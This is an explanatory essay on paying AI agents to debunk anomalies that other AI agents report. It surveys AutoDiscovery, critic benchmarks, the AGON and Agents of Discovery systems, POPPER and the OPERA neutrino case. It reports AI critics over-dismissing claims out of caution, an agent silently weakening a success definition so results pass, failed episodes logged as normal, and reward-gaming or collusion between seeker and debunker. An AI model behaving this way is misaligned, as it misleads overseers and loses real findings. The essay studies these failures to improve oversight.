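# Paying AI agents to debunk claimed anomalies

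## Why pay one agent to explain away another's anomaly

An anomaly is a result that conflicts with an accepted law, a model or a well-founded expectation. Some anomalies are real effects and lead to new science. Others are artifacts, produced by something else, such as a faulty instrument, a software bug, contamination, or a selection effect, in which the way someone gathered the data creates the pattern. The result alone often does not show which it is. AI systems can now search data for surprising results by the hundred, so telling real effects from artifacts has become a practical problem. One proposed remedy is to have a second AI system examine the first one's output.

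The arrangement has three parties. The seeker is an agent rewarded for reporting anomalies. The debunker is an agent rewarded for finding the artifact behind a claimed anomaly. The payer is the person or organisation that sets both rewards and decides which claims deserve an expensive follow-up, such as a new experiment or a week of telescope time. An AI agent's "pay" is usually a number that a training process or search procedure tries to maximise, so a poorly chosen formula for that number leads to careless behaviour on a large scale.

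A payer could drop the debunker and reward the seeker only for anomalies that turn out to be real, but it would still need someone to judge each claim before its resolution, the event that settles whether the claim was real. That event may be an independent replication that comes years later, and the payer has to decide now what to follow up. The seeker is a poor choice of judge because it gains whenever its own claims pass.

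### A seeker rewarded for surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a working seeker built by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI. The system starts with a dataset and no research question. A large language model (LLM) proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about its outcome, then writes the code, runs it and analyses the output. The system repeats this up to a fixed budget, 500 hypotheses per dataset in the main experiments, and looks for results that surprise the LLM.

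To measure surprise, the system repeatedly asks the LLM whether the hypothesis is true, first without the experimental result and then with it. With GPT-4o, it asks 30 times in each condition. The answers vary, and the system uses the share of "true" answers as a proxy for the strength of the model's belief. If k of n answers are "true" beforehand, the prior belief is a Beta distribution (a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability) with mean (1 + k)/(2 + n). If m of n answers are "true" afterwards, the system adds them to the earlier ones, and the mean becomes (1 + k + m)/(2 + 2n). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how far the second lies from the first.

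The 2025 version used a cruder reward, which was 1 if the mean belief crossed 0.5 in either direction and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the experiment, giving a mean of 25/32, or 0.78. If it answers "true" only 3 times out of 30 afterwards, the mean falls to 28/62, or 0.45, and the reward is 1. If it answers "true" 10 times afterwards, the mean falls only to 0.56 and the reward is 0. In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced this rule with a continuous reward that grows with the size of the shift in the mean.

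Neither formula depends on whether the result is real. Suppose reversed labels in one column of the dataset make a well-known positive relationship come out negative. The model's belief shifts when it reads the output, and the error earns the same reward as a true reversal would. Under the continuous formula, a gross error can even earn more than a modest discovery because it shifts belief further.

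The search procedure would probably make this worse. AutoDiscovery uses Monte Carlo tree search, which divides effort between branches that have scored well so far and branches it has hardly tried. Each new hypothesis builds on the earlier results in its branch. A reversed column would continue to produce surprises, so the search would keep returning to it. Such a fault is a systematic error, which shifts every measurement the same way, so more data from the same source does not remove it.

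Agarwal and colleagues report that, across 21 datasets, their search found 5 to 29% more results that surprised the LLM than rival search methods did, and that 67% of the surprising results also surprised human annotators with advanced degrees in technical fields. Both figures measure surprise, not whether a finding would hold up in new data. Among the limitations, they warn that the LLM occasionally introduces attributes that the dataset does not contain, that instructions in the prompt do not fully prevent this, and that without human oversight the outcome may be "scientifically spurious findings".

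Annotators also checked a sample of 175 experiments from one dataset and judged that the code carried out the planned experiment faithfully in 98% of cases. The other 2% can still account for a large share of the apparent surprises. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 experiments are faulty, that the model's expectations are right 99 times in 100, and that half of the faulty runs happen to contradict them. The sound experiments then yield about ten real surprises, and the faulty ones yield ten false ones. About half of the surprises the seeker is paid for are artifacts, even though only 2% of the runs were faulty. This proportion rises as the model's expectations become more accurate, because there are fewer real surprises to find while the fault rate stays the same.

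### Checking has become the slow part

Machines can produce claims much faster than people can check them, so a high share of artifacts is more than a nuisance. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model had produced the results, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation behind the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will need years to work out exactly what the model proved.

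Although only a few of these claimed proofs contradict what experts had believed, and none is an anomaly in the strict sense, they are a useful example because mathematics should be easy to check. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer verify each step of an argument once someone has translated it into code. Experimental science has no equivalent. Yet by Hindustan Times' count, only 127 of the 372 problems (about a third) came with Lean code at release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results. The two figures may count different units, or OpenAI may have added code in between, as it had said it would.

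Errors surfaced within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it would be just as low if hardly anyone had looked for errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

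Lean-verified proofs can also need further checking. In September, OpenAI published a Lean-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes how a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. The machine check therefore succeeded, but readers cannot rely on it to confirm the paper's written argument.

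The published results are also a selection, which makes them harder to check. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the prompt, which told the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. That instruction gives a seeker a strong incentive to produce something that looks like a solution. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell how often it produced a convincing but wrong solution.

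Expert attention is the scarce resource. A debunking agent that works as fast as the agent that searches for anomalies could direct that attention to where it is most needed, but whether it would depends on what the payer rewards.

### Four outcomes and two separate qualities

For each claim, the debunker gives a verdict, which is its probability that the claim is an artifact. The payer or the debunker then accepts or dismisses the claim. The claim is either real or an artifact, so there are four possible outcomes.

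| | Accepted | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | Correct acceptance | False dismissal |
| Artifact | False alarm | Correct dismissal |

A false alarm wastes follow-up money and may put an error into the literature, while a false dismissal loses a discovery. That loss tends to go unnoticed because people seldom go back to a claim after someone has explained it away.

How often each error occurs depends on the debunker's discrimination and its threshold. Discrimination is how well it tells artifacts from real effects by giving artifacts higher verdicts. The threshold is how high a verdict must be before the debunker dismisses the anomaly as an artifact.

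Suppose a reasonably good debunker reviews 100 claims, of which 5 are real and 95 are artifacts, and gives each a probability of being an artifact. If the payer dismisses only claims rated above 0.9, that removes 90 artifacts and 1 real effect, leaving nine claims to follow up, four of them real. If the payer lowers the threshold to 0.6, that removes 94 artifacts and 3 real effects, leaving three claims, two of them real. The debunker's verdicts, and its ability to tell artifacts from real effects, are the same in both cases. Which threshold is better depends on what a follow-up costs and what a lost discovery is worth, and the debunker has no special knowledge of either.

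A debunker that answers 0.95 for every claim without examining any of them is exactly right on average, since 95% of the claims are artifacts. But its answers don't distinguish the artifacts from the other claims. Any threshold below 0.95 dismisses every claim and any threshold above it accepts every claim, so the payer can't tell which five to keep.

### What the same hundred claims pay

The obvious reward for a debunker, one unit for each claim it dismisses, gives it no reason to read the claims. It can earn the maximum of 100 units by dismissing all 100 unread, and it earns less if it reads them and decides not to dismiss some.

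The natural fix, paying only for correct dismissals, does not work either. A debunker that dismisses everything is right about 95 claims and earns 95 units, the maximum. A perfect debunker, which dismisses every artifact and spares every real effect, also earns 95. The debunker therefore has no financial reason to spare real effects, and if examining a claim takes any effort, it has a reason to dismiss everything instead.

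| Policy | Artifacts dismissed | Real effects dismissed | Pay per dismissal | Pay per correct dismissal | Pay per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Good debunker, bar at 0.9 | 90 | 1 | 91 | 90 | 94 |
| Good debunker, bar at 0.6 | 94 | 3 | 97 | 94 | 96 |
| Perfect debunker | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 100 |

The last column shows a rule that also pays for correct acceptances. A perfect debunker scores highest under this rule, but dismissing every claim still scores 95, compared with 94 for the good debunker that correctly accepts four of the five discoveries. When real effects are this rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a debunker's usefulness.

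A payer can add a penalty for false dismissals. Suppose the debunker gains one unit for each correct dismissal and loses c units for each real effect it dismisses. Blanket dismissal then earns 95 − 5c, and the good debunker with the bar at 0.9 earns 90 − c. The good debunker earns more once c exceeds 1.25, so a modest fine is enough.

The weak point of that calculation is its assumption that the payer discovers every false dismissal. Suppose the payer credits each dismissal as correct unless later evidence overturns it, and that such evidence turns up for only a fraction q of the dismissed real effects. Blanket dismissal now earns 100 − 5q(1 + c), against 91 − q(1 + c) for the good debunker, so the fine works only if q(1 + c) is greater than 2.25. If one false dismissal in ten comes to light, c has to exceed 21.5. And q is likely to be small, because a dismissal stops people from investigating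 a claim further. The payer can raise q by following up some dismissed claims at random, which costs money. Fines this large also make it safer for an unsure debunker to let artifacts through.

### What a debunker can hand over

So far the debunker has delivered only a number. It might deliver more, and the form of what it delivers affects how soon the payer can check it.

The most useful thing a debunker can produce is a specific fault, such as the sign error in the OpenAI manuscripts. Once someone has pointed it out, others can confirm it without rereading the whole paper and trace which other results depend on it. In an experiment, the corresponding test is to repair the fault and see whether the anomaly goes away. This test matters because most complicated experiments contain some flaw, and a debunker rewarded for finding any flaw will find harmless ones.

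A debunker can also show that a claim is wrong without locating the error. In mathematics, a counterexample to a theorem shows that the proof contains a mistake, even if nobody has found the faulty line. For an empirical anomaly, the debunker would derive a further consequence that must follow if the effect is real and show that observations exclude it. This can be as decisive as identifying the error, but the derivation uses accepted theory, which the anomaly may be evidence against. If the derivation assumes the law in question, it doesn't refute the claim.

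The third product is a bare probability. It takes the least work to produce, and the payer has no direct way to check it until the claim is resolved. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination" when asked about the new results. The quoted answer names no specific error, so a reader can't tell whether it is a sound judgement or a reflex against bold claims. A low probability can also rest entirely on the catch-all, the hypothesis that some unidentified artifact explains the result. A payer cannot simply forbid that hypothesis, since it is often true, but it is always available, so a payer cannot pay for it as though it were a finding.

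### Which parts exist

At least one system, AutoDiscovery, already has a seeker, though its reward steers a search and does not retrain the underlying model. Automatic checkers also exist, such as Lean for mathematics. AutoDiscovery has an "experiment reviewer", an LLM instructed to compare the code, output and analysis with the original plan. If it finds a problem, the system revises the experiment once. But this reviewer is not rewarded for finding an artifact or penalized for missing one. Its task is also narrower than a debunker's, so an experiment that faithfully follows its plan would probably pass even if the dataset's labels were reversed.

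The full arrangement is a proposal in which a debunker's reward depends on how claims later turn out, and a payer balances that reward against the seeker's. AutoDiscovery does not include it, though other developers may have tried it. People have long checked one another's surprising results under many kinds of incentives, and their experience is relevant to the choices a payer would face.

One of those choices is how to pay when a claim is resolved late or never. Proper scoring rules, payment formulas that give the highest expected pay for stating one's true probability, help only if the claim is eventually resolved. Another is how to check whether the debunker dismisses real discoveries, for which physicists have used blind injection, secretly adding a synthetic signal to the data. The payer must also decide how much credit an appeal to the catch-all deserves, and whether to insist on a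 named fault when a general argument already looks decisive. The seeker and debunker could also collude at the payer's expense, for instance if the seeker files easy artifacts for the debunker to debunk. The scheme resembles debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, so a payer would want to know whether a later measurement can settle disputes that such a judge cannot.

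## AI research agents checked by AI critics

Several research groups have tested language models as critics of scientific work. The critics follow written instructions, and nobody rewards them for verdicts that later prove right, so the results show how a debunker might behave without any incentive from a payer. Most of the tasks are similar to debunking but not the same. In one, the critic judges whether a research plan could test its hypothesis, and in another, an agent answers questions from a dataset that contradicts the textbook.

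### Strictness and discrimination

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests teams of AI agents that check AI-generated scientific claims. It covers five language models and three domains: biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. Its main measure is the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. (Astronomers who vet planet candidates use the complement, which they call reliability.)

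The checking was supposed to lower that rate, but it mainly caused many more false dismissals, because models answered "uncertain" when they risked a wrong classification. In many conditions critics accepted no claims, which left the false discovery rate undefined (zero divided by zero). A payer who follows up only on accepted claims misses a real effect whether it is marked "uncertain" or "artifact".

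Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious in this way, but GPT-5.4 labelled nearly all claims valid, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. Newer models have superseded all three.

A critic that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the test set. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, so its rate of 0.75 probably means that about three quarters of the claims in that condition were false. If it did the same with the hundred claims in the earlier example, 95 of which were artifacts, its rate would be about 0.95. The benchmark's abstract gives neither the number of claims nor the share that were false. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 failed to filter out false claims, but its false discovery rate would be different on a test set with a different share of them.

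A larger test can separate a critic's strictness from its ability. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and kept papers whose reviewers agreed closely about methodological soundness. They removed the results from each paper, leaving a hypothesis and an experimental plan. The final set has 1,099 plans, 641 of high soundness and 458 of low soundness by the reviewers' scores. Twelve models then classified each plan as high or low.

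Under a standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound plans on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Under a harsher prompt, with instructions to answer "low" unless the idea and the design were clearly strong, approval fell to 19.9% for unsound plans and 36.2% for sound ones.

The gap between a critic's approval rates for sound and unsound plans roughly measures how well it tells them apart. A critic that guesses at random approves both equally often, so its gap is zero however strict it is.

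| Model | Prompt | Sound plans approved (%) | Unsound plans approved (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | Standard | 91.8 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| Mean of 12 models | Harsh | 36.2 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 74.6 | 35.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Harsh | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 97.2 | 71.8 | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Harsh | 66.4 | 27.8 | 38.6 |

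The gap barely changed on average. The harsher prompt moved the threshold but did not make the models better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

The harsher prompt helped Claude Opus 4.6 because it was so lenient under the standard one. But GPT-5.4 was already the strictest of the twelve models, and it rejected all 1,099 plans under the harsher prompt. When each model uses the prompt that suits it better, the two have almost the same gap, as one would expect if they were similarly good at telling plans apart but had different default thresholds. Both models now have successors.

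One of the study's results seems to contradict this reading. Ho and colleagues also had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. Against their judgements, the models' macro F1 score, which averages a measure of accuracy over sound and unsound plans, rose from about 49 to about 57 under the harsher prompt. Against the reviewers' scores for the full set, it had fallen from 55 to 51. But GPT-5.4 rejected all 327 plans, and its score implies that the researchers considered about three quarters of them unsound. A critic that rejects more plans will do well on such a set. Against the same judgements, the gap between the two approval rates narrowed from about 26 points to about 18.

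Models' strictness also differs between the two benchmarks. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything in *Propose, Critique, Falsify* but was the strictest model in SoundnessBench. GPT-4o was too cautious in the first but, under the standard prompt, approved 94.5% of unsound plans in the second. A payer therefore can't measure a model's strictness once and correct for it afterwards. It would be safer to ask the model for a probability and set the acceptance threshold separately, though neither benchmark shows how informative such probabilities would be.

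More information and larger models did not solve the problem. Ho and colleagues tried ScholarEval, which searches the literature before scoring an idea. At its most balanced setting, it still approved 65.7% of the unsound plans. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models approved more plans, both sound and unsound.

GPT-5.4 did catch gross faults. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound plans, its approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. Its approval therefore depends on the plan's content, and it could serve as a cheap filter for obvious errors, though the artifacts that trouble scientists for months are usually subtler.

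SoundnessBench is a limited guide to debunking. The reviewers had seen full papers, including results that the models never saw, and the plans come only from machine learning. It also does not establish how well human experts would do on the same task.

### Evidence against expectation

A debunker has to examine a result, whereas a critic can judge a plan without any data. The debunker's verdict is useful only if it depends on what the result shows.

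*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents notice false results in the middle of a project. Cui converted 30 neuroscience papers into branching sequences of questions, studies and findings. The agent picks a question, proposes a study and reads a description of the outcome. It then repeats the study, explores another question or draws a conclusion. The environment sometimes returns a plausible fake result that contradicts the paper, at a rate Cui controls. A fake counts as detected if the agent immediately asks to repeat the study. Cui tested o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all since superseded.

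As a control, Cui took the fake results out of the project and asked the models directly whether each statement was scientifically valid. Many models were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Inside the project, the detection rate could fall even lower. Cui attributes the drop to the length and complexity of the task, where keeping a coherent account of the project makes models less likely to question the latest result.

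That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. In the control, the models only had to answer a question about validity. In the project, the agent had to choose a repeat over two other options that would have moved the work forward. The agents also asked for repeats much less often after true results than after fake ones. This suggests that they could partly tell the two apart but were slow to object, so they may have held back even when they could tell that something was wrong.

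The poor score in the control may also have a simpler cause. A summary of a few sentences may not contain any sign that a plausible result is false. A critic could check the original recordings and analysis code, but a debunker who is paid to assess only the seeker's summary will probably have to guess.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents the data. Their main test used 18 questions about single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question they prepared several versions of the files. In one, they shuffled irrelevant details and left the evidence intact. In another, they removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the gene in question. In a third, they reversed the evidence so that the data supported another answer, for instance by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell. They used a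 statistic chosen in advance to confirm that every edit had the intended effect.

The reversed files are close to anomalies in the strict sense, since many conflict with established biology. Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data, so most of their accuracy did not depend on the files. Given the reversed files, they followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

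Zhang and Li acknowledge that a scientist might also distrust data that contradict well-known biology. But most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. A debunking agent needs to report the conflict, because giving the textbook answer without comment dismisses the anomaly before anyone else can see it. If the agent reports the conflict and argues that the file is faulty, it has done its job, even if it turns out to be mistaken.

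Agents behaved similarly when evidence was missing. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies a certain type of cell. The agent noted that the gene was absent from the dataset but still answered PECAM1, as the only option left. Claude models stated that the data could not settle the question in 35% of the runs with withdrawn evidence, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway.

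Zhang and Li combine these tests into one measure, which credits a correct answer only if the agent also reacts to withdrawn evidence and follows reversed evidence. The Claude models fall from 95% to 41% on it. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scores 35%, while the older, less accurate Haiku 4.5 scores 56%. Part of Haiku's lead comes from changing its answer when evidence is withdrawn without saying that evidence is missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra score 33% and 35%. Newer models have replaced Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, but these results are too recent to dismiss as the failings of an old generation. However, they rest on only 18 questions, with three runs per model on each.

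In the most informative experiment, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the data and the text. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents had been able to analyse the data all along, but their expectations about familiar genes had apparently overridden the analysis.

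A payer could use the same technique on a debunker by asking for one verdict with the names hidden and another with them visible. The difference would show how much the verdict depends on the debunker's expectations. Those expectations are somewhat useful, but the payer already knows that most anomalies are artifacts and is paying for what the debunker can learn from the particular case.

The grading criteria also matter. Zhang and Li had two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, judge the runs with the benchmark's original answers in hand. A run that followed the reversed data outscored one that ignored it in only about 12% of comparisons with one judge and 10% with the other. When Zhang and Li told the judges to grade whether the answer followed from the data, the figure rose above 70%. A payer who rewarded a debunker for agreeing with accepted answers would therefore train it to overlook anomalies.

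### Critics inside working research systems

Benchmarks test one judgement at a time, whereas critics in a working system see plans, code, logs and figures, and have several chances to catch an error. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs many research projects in parallel. At each stage, one agent produces work and a critic reviews it. The critic has no memory of the earlier conversation and, where possible, runs on a different model. During experiments, an auditor checks the code and results, and a separate reviewer later assesses the evidence as a whole.

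Serious errors still got past the AI critics. In one robotics project, a trained policy never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes, yet every episode was logged as completing normally. In robotics experiments, agents also treated videos of grippers closing on empty air as valid evidence. In another case, a success rate jumped from 0 to 100% because the system had weakened the definition of success without disclosing it.

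In one case, a bug had inverted a search algorithm's reward, so the algorithm always expanded the worst option and performed badly. When asked for an explanation, the system attributed the problem to the way the algorithm balances exploration against known good moves, without having inspected the reward values. This was a false debunking that named a specific, expert-sounding cause, and a payer who rewarded any named fault would have paid for it. Repairing the supposed fault and rerunning the search would probably have exposed the mistake, because the reward would still have been inverted.

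Agon's critics also rejected ideas they should have kept. Reviewers tended to give low scores to ideas that were unlikely to work but valuable if they did, so Sun and colleagues made them score likelihood and impact separately. In another case, a reviewer who had read only the abstract of an earlier paper claimed that the paper conflicted with a proposed idea. No conflict existed, but no agent had the job of contesting the objection, and the agent revising the idea accepted it and changed the idea. After several such rounds, the idea had become safe and uninteresting.

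The developers' own case reports show that independent critics can all miss a glaring anomaly, but not how likely that is. Sun and colleagues do not say how often each failure occurred or what share of faults the critics caught. They also do not say which version of the system produced each failure, although it can run on a mixture of tools and model families, including Claude Code, Codex, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

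*Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on data from the LHC Olympics, a public challenge in which physicists search simulated particle collisions for hidden signs of new particles. In the main task, the agents received one file with 121,352 ordinary background events and 772 signal events, all unlabeled. The signal came from a hypothetical particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV. A second file contained only background events and served as a reference.

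A researcher agent directs the work and asks a coder agent to write programs. Each program that passes an automatic check for syntax and style goes to a code reviewer, which compares it with the request. A logic reviewer examines the researcher's reasoning, but only when the researcher asks. Both reviewers start each review with no memory of earlier ones.

The score measures how much an agent's selection of events makes the signal stand out. It is the fraction of signal events kept, divided by the square root of the fraction of background events kept. A selection that keeps half of the signal and 1% of the background scores 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a selection that keeps everything scores 1. Diefenbacher and colleagues ran each model 16 times. Among successful runs, the best score each run's selection could reach averaged 1.28 for GPT-4o, 1.78 for o4-mini, 3.36 for GPT-4.1 and 4.46 for GPT-5. The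 best solutions matched state-of-the-art human results. The runs took place in August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

Diefenbacher and colleagues report no runs without the reviewers, so we can't tell how much the reviewers contributed. One episode shows that they were not a reliable safeguard. In a GPT-4.1 run, the system reported that nearly 100% of the events were signal, when the true figure was 0.6%. The coder had accidentally given the classifier the labels that showed which file each event came from. The researcher agent recognised that the result was highly unlikely but misidentified the cause, and the same mistake appeared when it repeated the analysis.

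The agents also never had to search data without a signal, since the background-only file was always a reference they knew to be clean. The study can therefore show how often they missed a real effect, but it provides little evidence of how often they would announce a false one. GPT-4o's results suggest that false discoveries could be common. The model reported very small p-values, meaning that its data would be very unlikely if no new particle existed, and generally claimed a large share of signal, even though its selections barely separated signal from background.

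GPT-4.1 made the opposite error in a harder version of the task, with 500 signal events among 500,000. In one run its classifier scored about 30, an excellent result, but the agent saw that most events had a classifier output close to 0.5, concluded that there was no new physics and tried nothing else. When only one event in a thousand is signal, most outputs should lie near 0.5 even if the search has succeeded. Adding runs without the reviewers and runs on background alone would show whether a critic reduces either kind of error.

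### Falsification as a standard

Statistical methods can limit false alarms without depending on how strict a critic is. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientific claims must face tests that could refute them. POPPER starts with the null hypothesis, the assumption that the claimed effect does not exist, and tries to refute it.

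One agent derives a measurable prediction from the null hypothesis. For instance, if a gene has nothing to do with a disease, it should be equally active in cell types the disease involves and in other cell types. A second agent tests the prediction and returns a p-value. If the evidence is too weak, the first agent designs another test.

Repeated testing creates an obvious danger. Anyone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of at least one. POPPER deals with this by converting each p-value, p, into an e-value:

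e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.5 the formula becomes 0.5/√p, so weaker evidence gives a lower e-value. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, 0.25 gives 1, and 0.5 gives 0.71.

The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the claim only when the product reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of a false positive below a chosen level α. For a 5% level, the product must reach 20. Suppose the first two tests give p-values of 0.01 and 0.04. Their e-values are 5 and 2.5, so the product is 12.5, which is too low. A third test with a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to 8.8. A fourth with a p-value of 0.01 raises it to 44, and the system accepts the claim.

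The method works because an e-value averages no more than 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The product of the e-values then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game, who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. This holds no matter when the gambler stops, so the agents can keep testing without inflating the error rate.

The guarantee assumes that each tested consequence follows from the null hypothesis, that the agents choose each test without knowing the data it will use, and that the decision to stop depends only on evidence already collected. Language models do not automatically meet these conditions. For example, a model trained on a public dataset might use what it learned to choose tests that will succeed. Huang and colleagues restrict what the agents see and have another model check the tests for relevance, but they describe the result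 as an approximation.

POPPER's guarantee is also limited to errors due to chance. Its p-values are valid only if the measurements mean what they appear to mean. If a fault makes a gene look more active in every diseased sample, each test of that gene yields a small p-value, and the combined evidence for the claim grows with every repetition. POPPER would then accept the artifact as a real effect. It tests the hypothesis of no effect rather than the claim itself, so each refutation supports the claim. A debunker has to look for consequences that a real effect would have and an artifact would not.

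*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that the main job of research agents should be to refute claims. A coding agent can quickly test its program by running it, but an agent that analyses existing data has no such test, and each new choice of method can add another plausible account. Agents have made these analyses very easy to run, but they have made attempts at refutation equally easy, so researchers have less excuse for omitting them. Fa and Culjak propose that every claim produced with an agent's help but not backed by an experiment should come with the best attempt to refute it. Reviewers would then use their own agents to attack the main claim.

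They illustrate the problem with a public US health survey. One agent was told to find a link between higher vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods. The first reported that the depression score fell by 0.045 points for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported that the score rose by 0.005 points for the same increase, with a p-value of 0.855.

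Fa and Culjak present these conclusions as conflicting, but the estimates conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the first agent's estimate is −0.0045 points per nmol/L, which falls within the second agent's 95% confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. The second agent's analysis was less than half as precise and could not detect a small effect. If "no significant effect" counts as a successful refutation, a debunker can earn its reward by choosing a noisy method. A payer should require the debunker to show that its test would have detected an effect of the claimed size.

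The measurements in this section support part of the proposal. GPT-5.4's success with severe mismatches suggests that an automated attack will catch gross faults at little cost, which alone may justify making it routine. The suggestion that an agent should critique its own analysis is weaker. In *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, having models repeatedly refine their own work raised the false discovery rate in every model tested. Copies of one model may also share errors, so a critic built from the seeker's model could miss what the seeker missed.

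It is also unclear how much confidence a claim gains by surviving an attack, but the SoundnessBench averages allow a rough estimate. If a plan has an even chance of being sound, approval raises that chance to only about 55% under the standard prompt and about 65% under the harsh prompt. Rejection under the harsh prompt lowers it only to about 44%, because the models then reject most sound plans too. Rejection under the standard prompt, which does not tell the critic to object, is the most informative verdict and lowers the chance to about 24%.

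Fa and Culjak recognise that reanalysis has limits. They note that POPPER, as built, works only on existing databases, and they cite one of its false positives, in which a statistical association in one type of immune cell could be mistaken for evidence that a gene regulates another. They propose that agents design experiments to separate the competing explanations. Such experiments would address systematic errors, but until they are cheap, anyone reporting failed refutations also needs to report how often the same critic, with the same prompt, rejects claims already known to be true.

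## How OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos were explained

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a neutrino detector beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, had arrived sooner than light would have. The claim conflicted with special relativity. By the end of 2012, the same physicists had traced the result to two faults in their timing equipment, measured the effect of each, and shown that the neutrinos did not arrive early once the faults were corrected.

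### Timing neutrinos over 730 kilometres

Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that rarely interact with matter, so a beam of them can cross hundreds of kilometres of rock. CERN made its beam by firing protons at a graphite target, which produced short-lived particles that decayed into neutrinos. Light would take about 2.44 milliseconds to travel from CERN to Gran Sasso.

*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the collaboration timed the neutrinos' trip. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm. Matched GPS receivers and atomic clocks gave the two laboratories a common time. At Gran Sasso, a time signal travelled from the surface through 8.3 km of optical fibre to a master clock beside the detector.

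The departure time was harder to measure, because protons left the accelerator in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds and nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. The physicists therefore recorded the shape of every pulse that led to a detection, added the shapes together, and looked for the time shift that best matched the total to the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos.

The OPERA team also kept the analysis blind. They used outdated settings from 2006 until they had calibrated every delay, so that nobody could see the real result and let it influence the analysis. With those settings, the neutrinos appeared to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds (ns) earlier than light would have. Corrections of 987.8 ns reduced this to 60.7 ns, with a statistical error of 6.9 ns and a systematic error of 7.4 ns. The neutrinos seemed to be faster than light by about 25 parts in a million.

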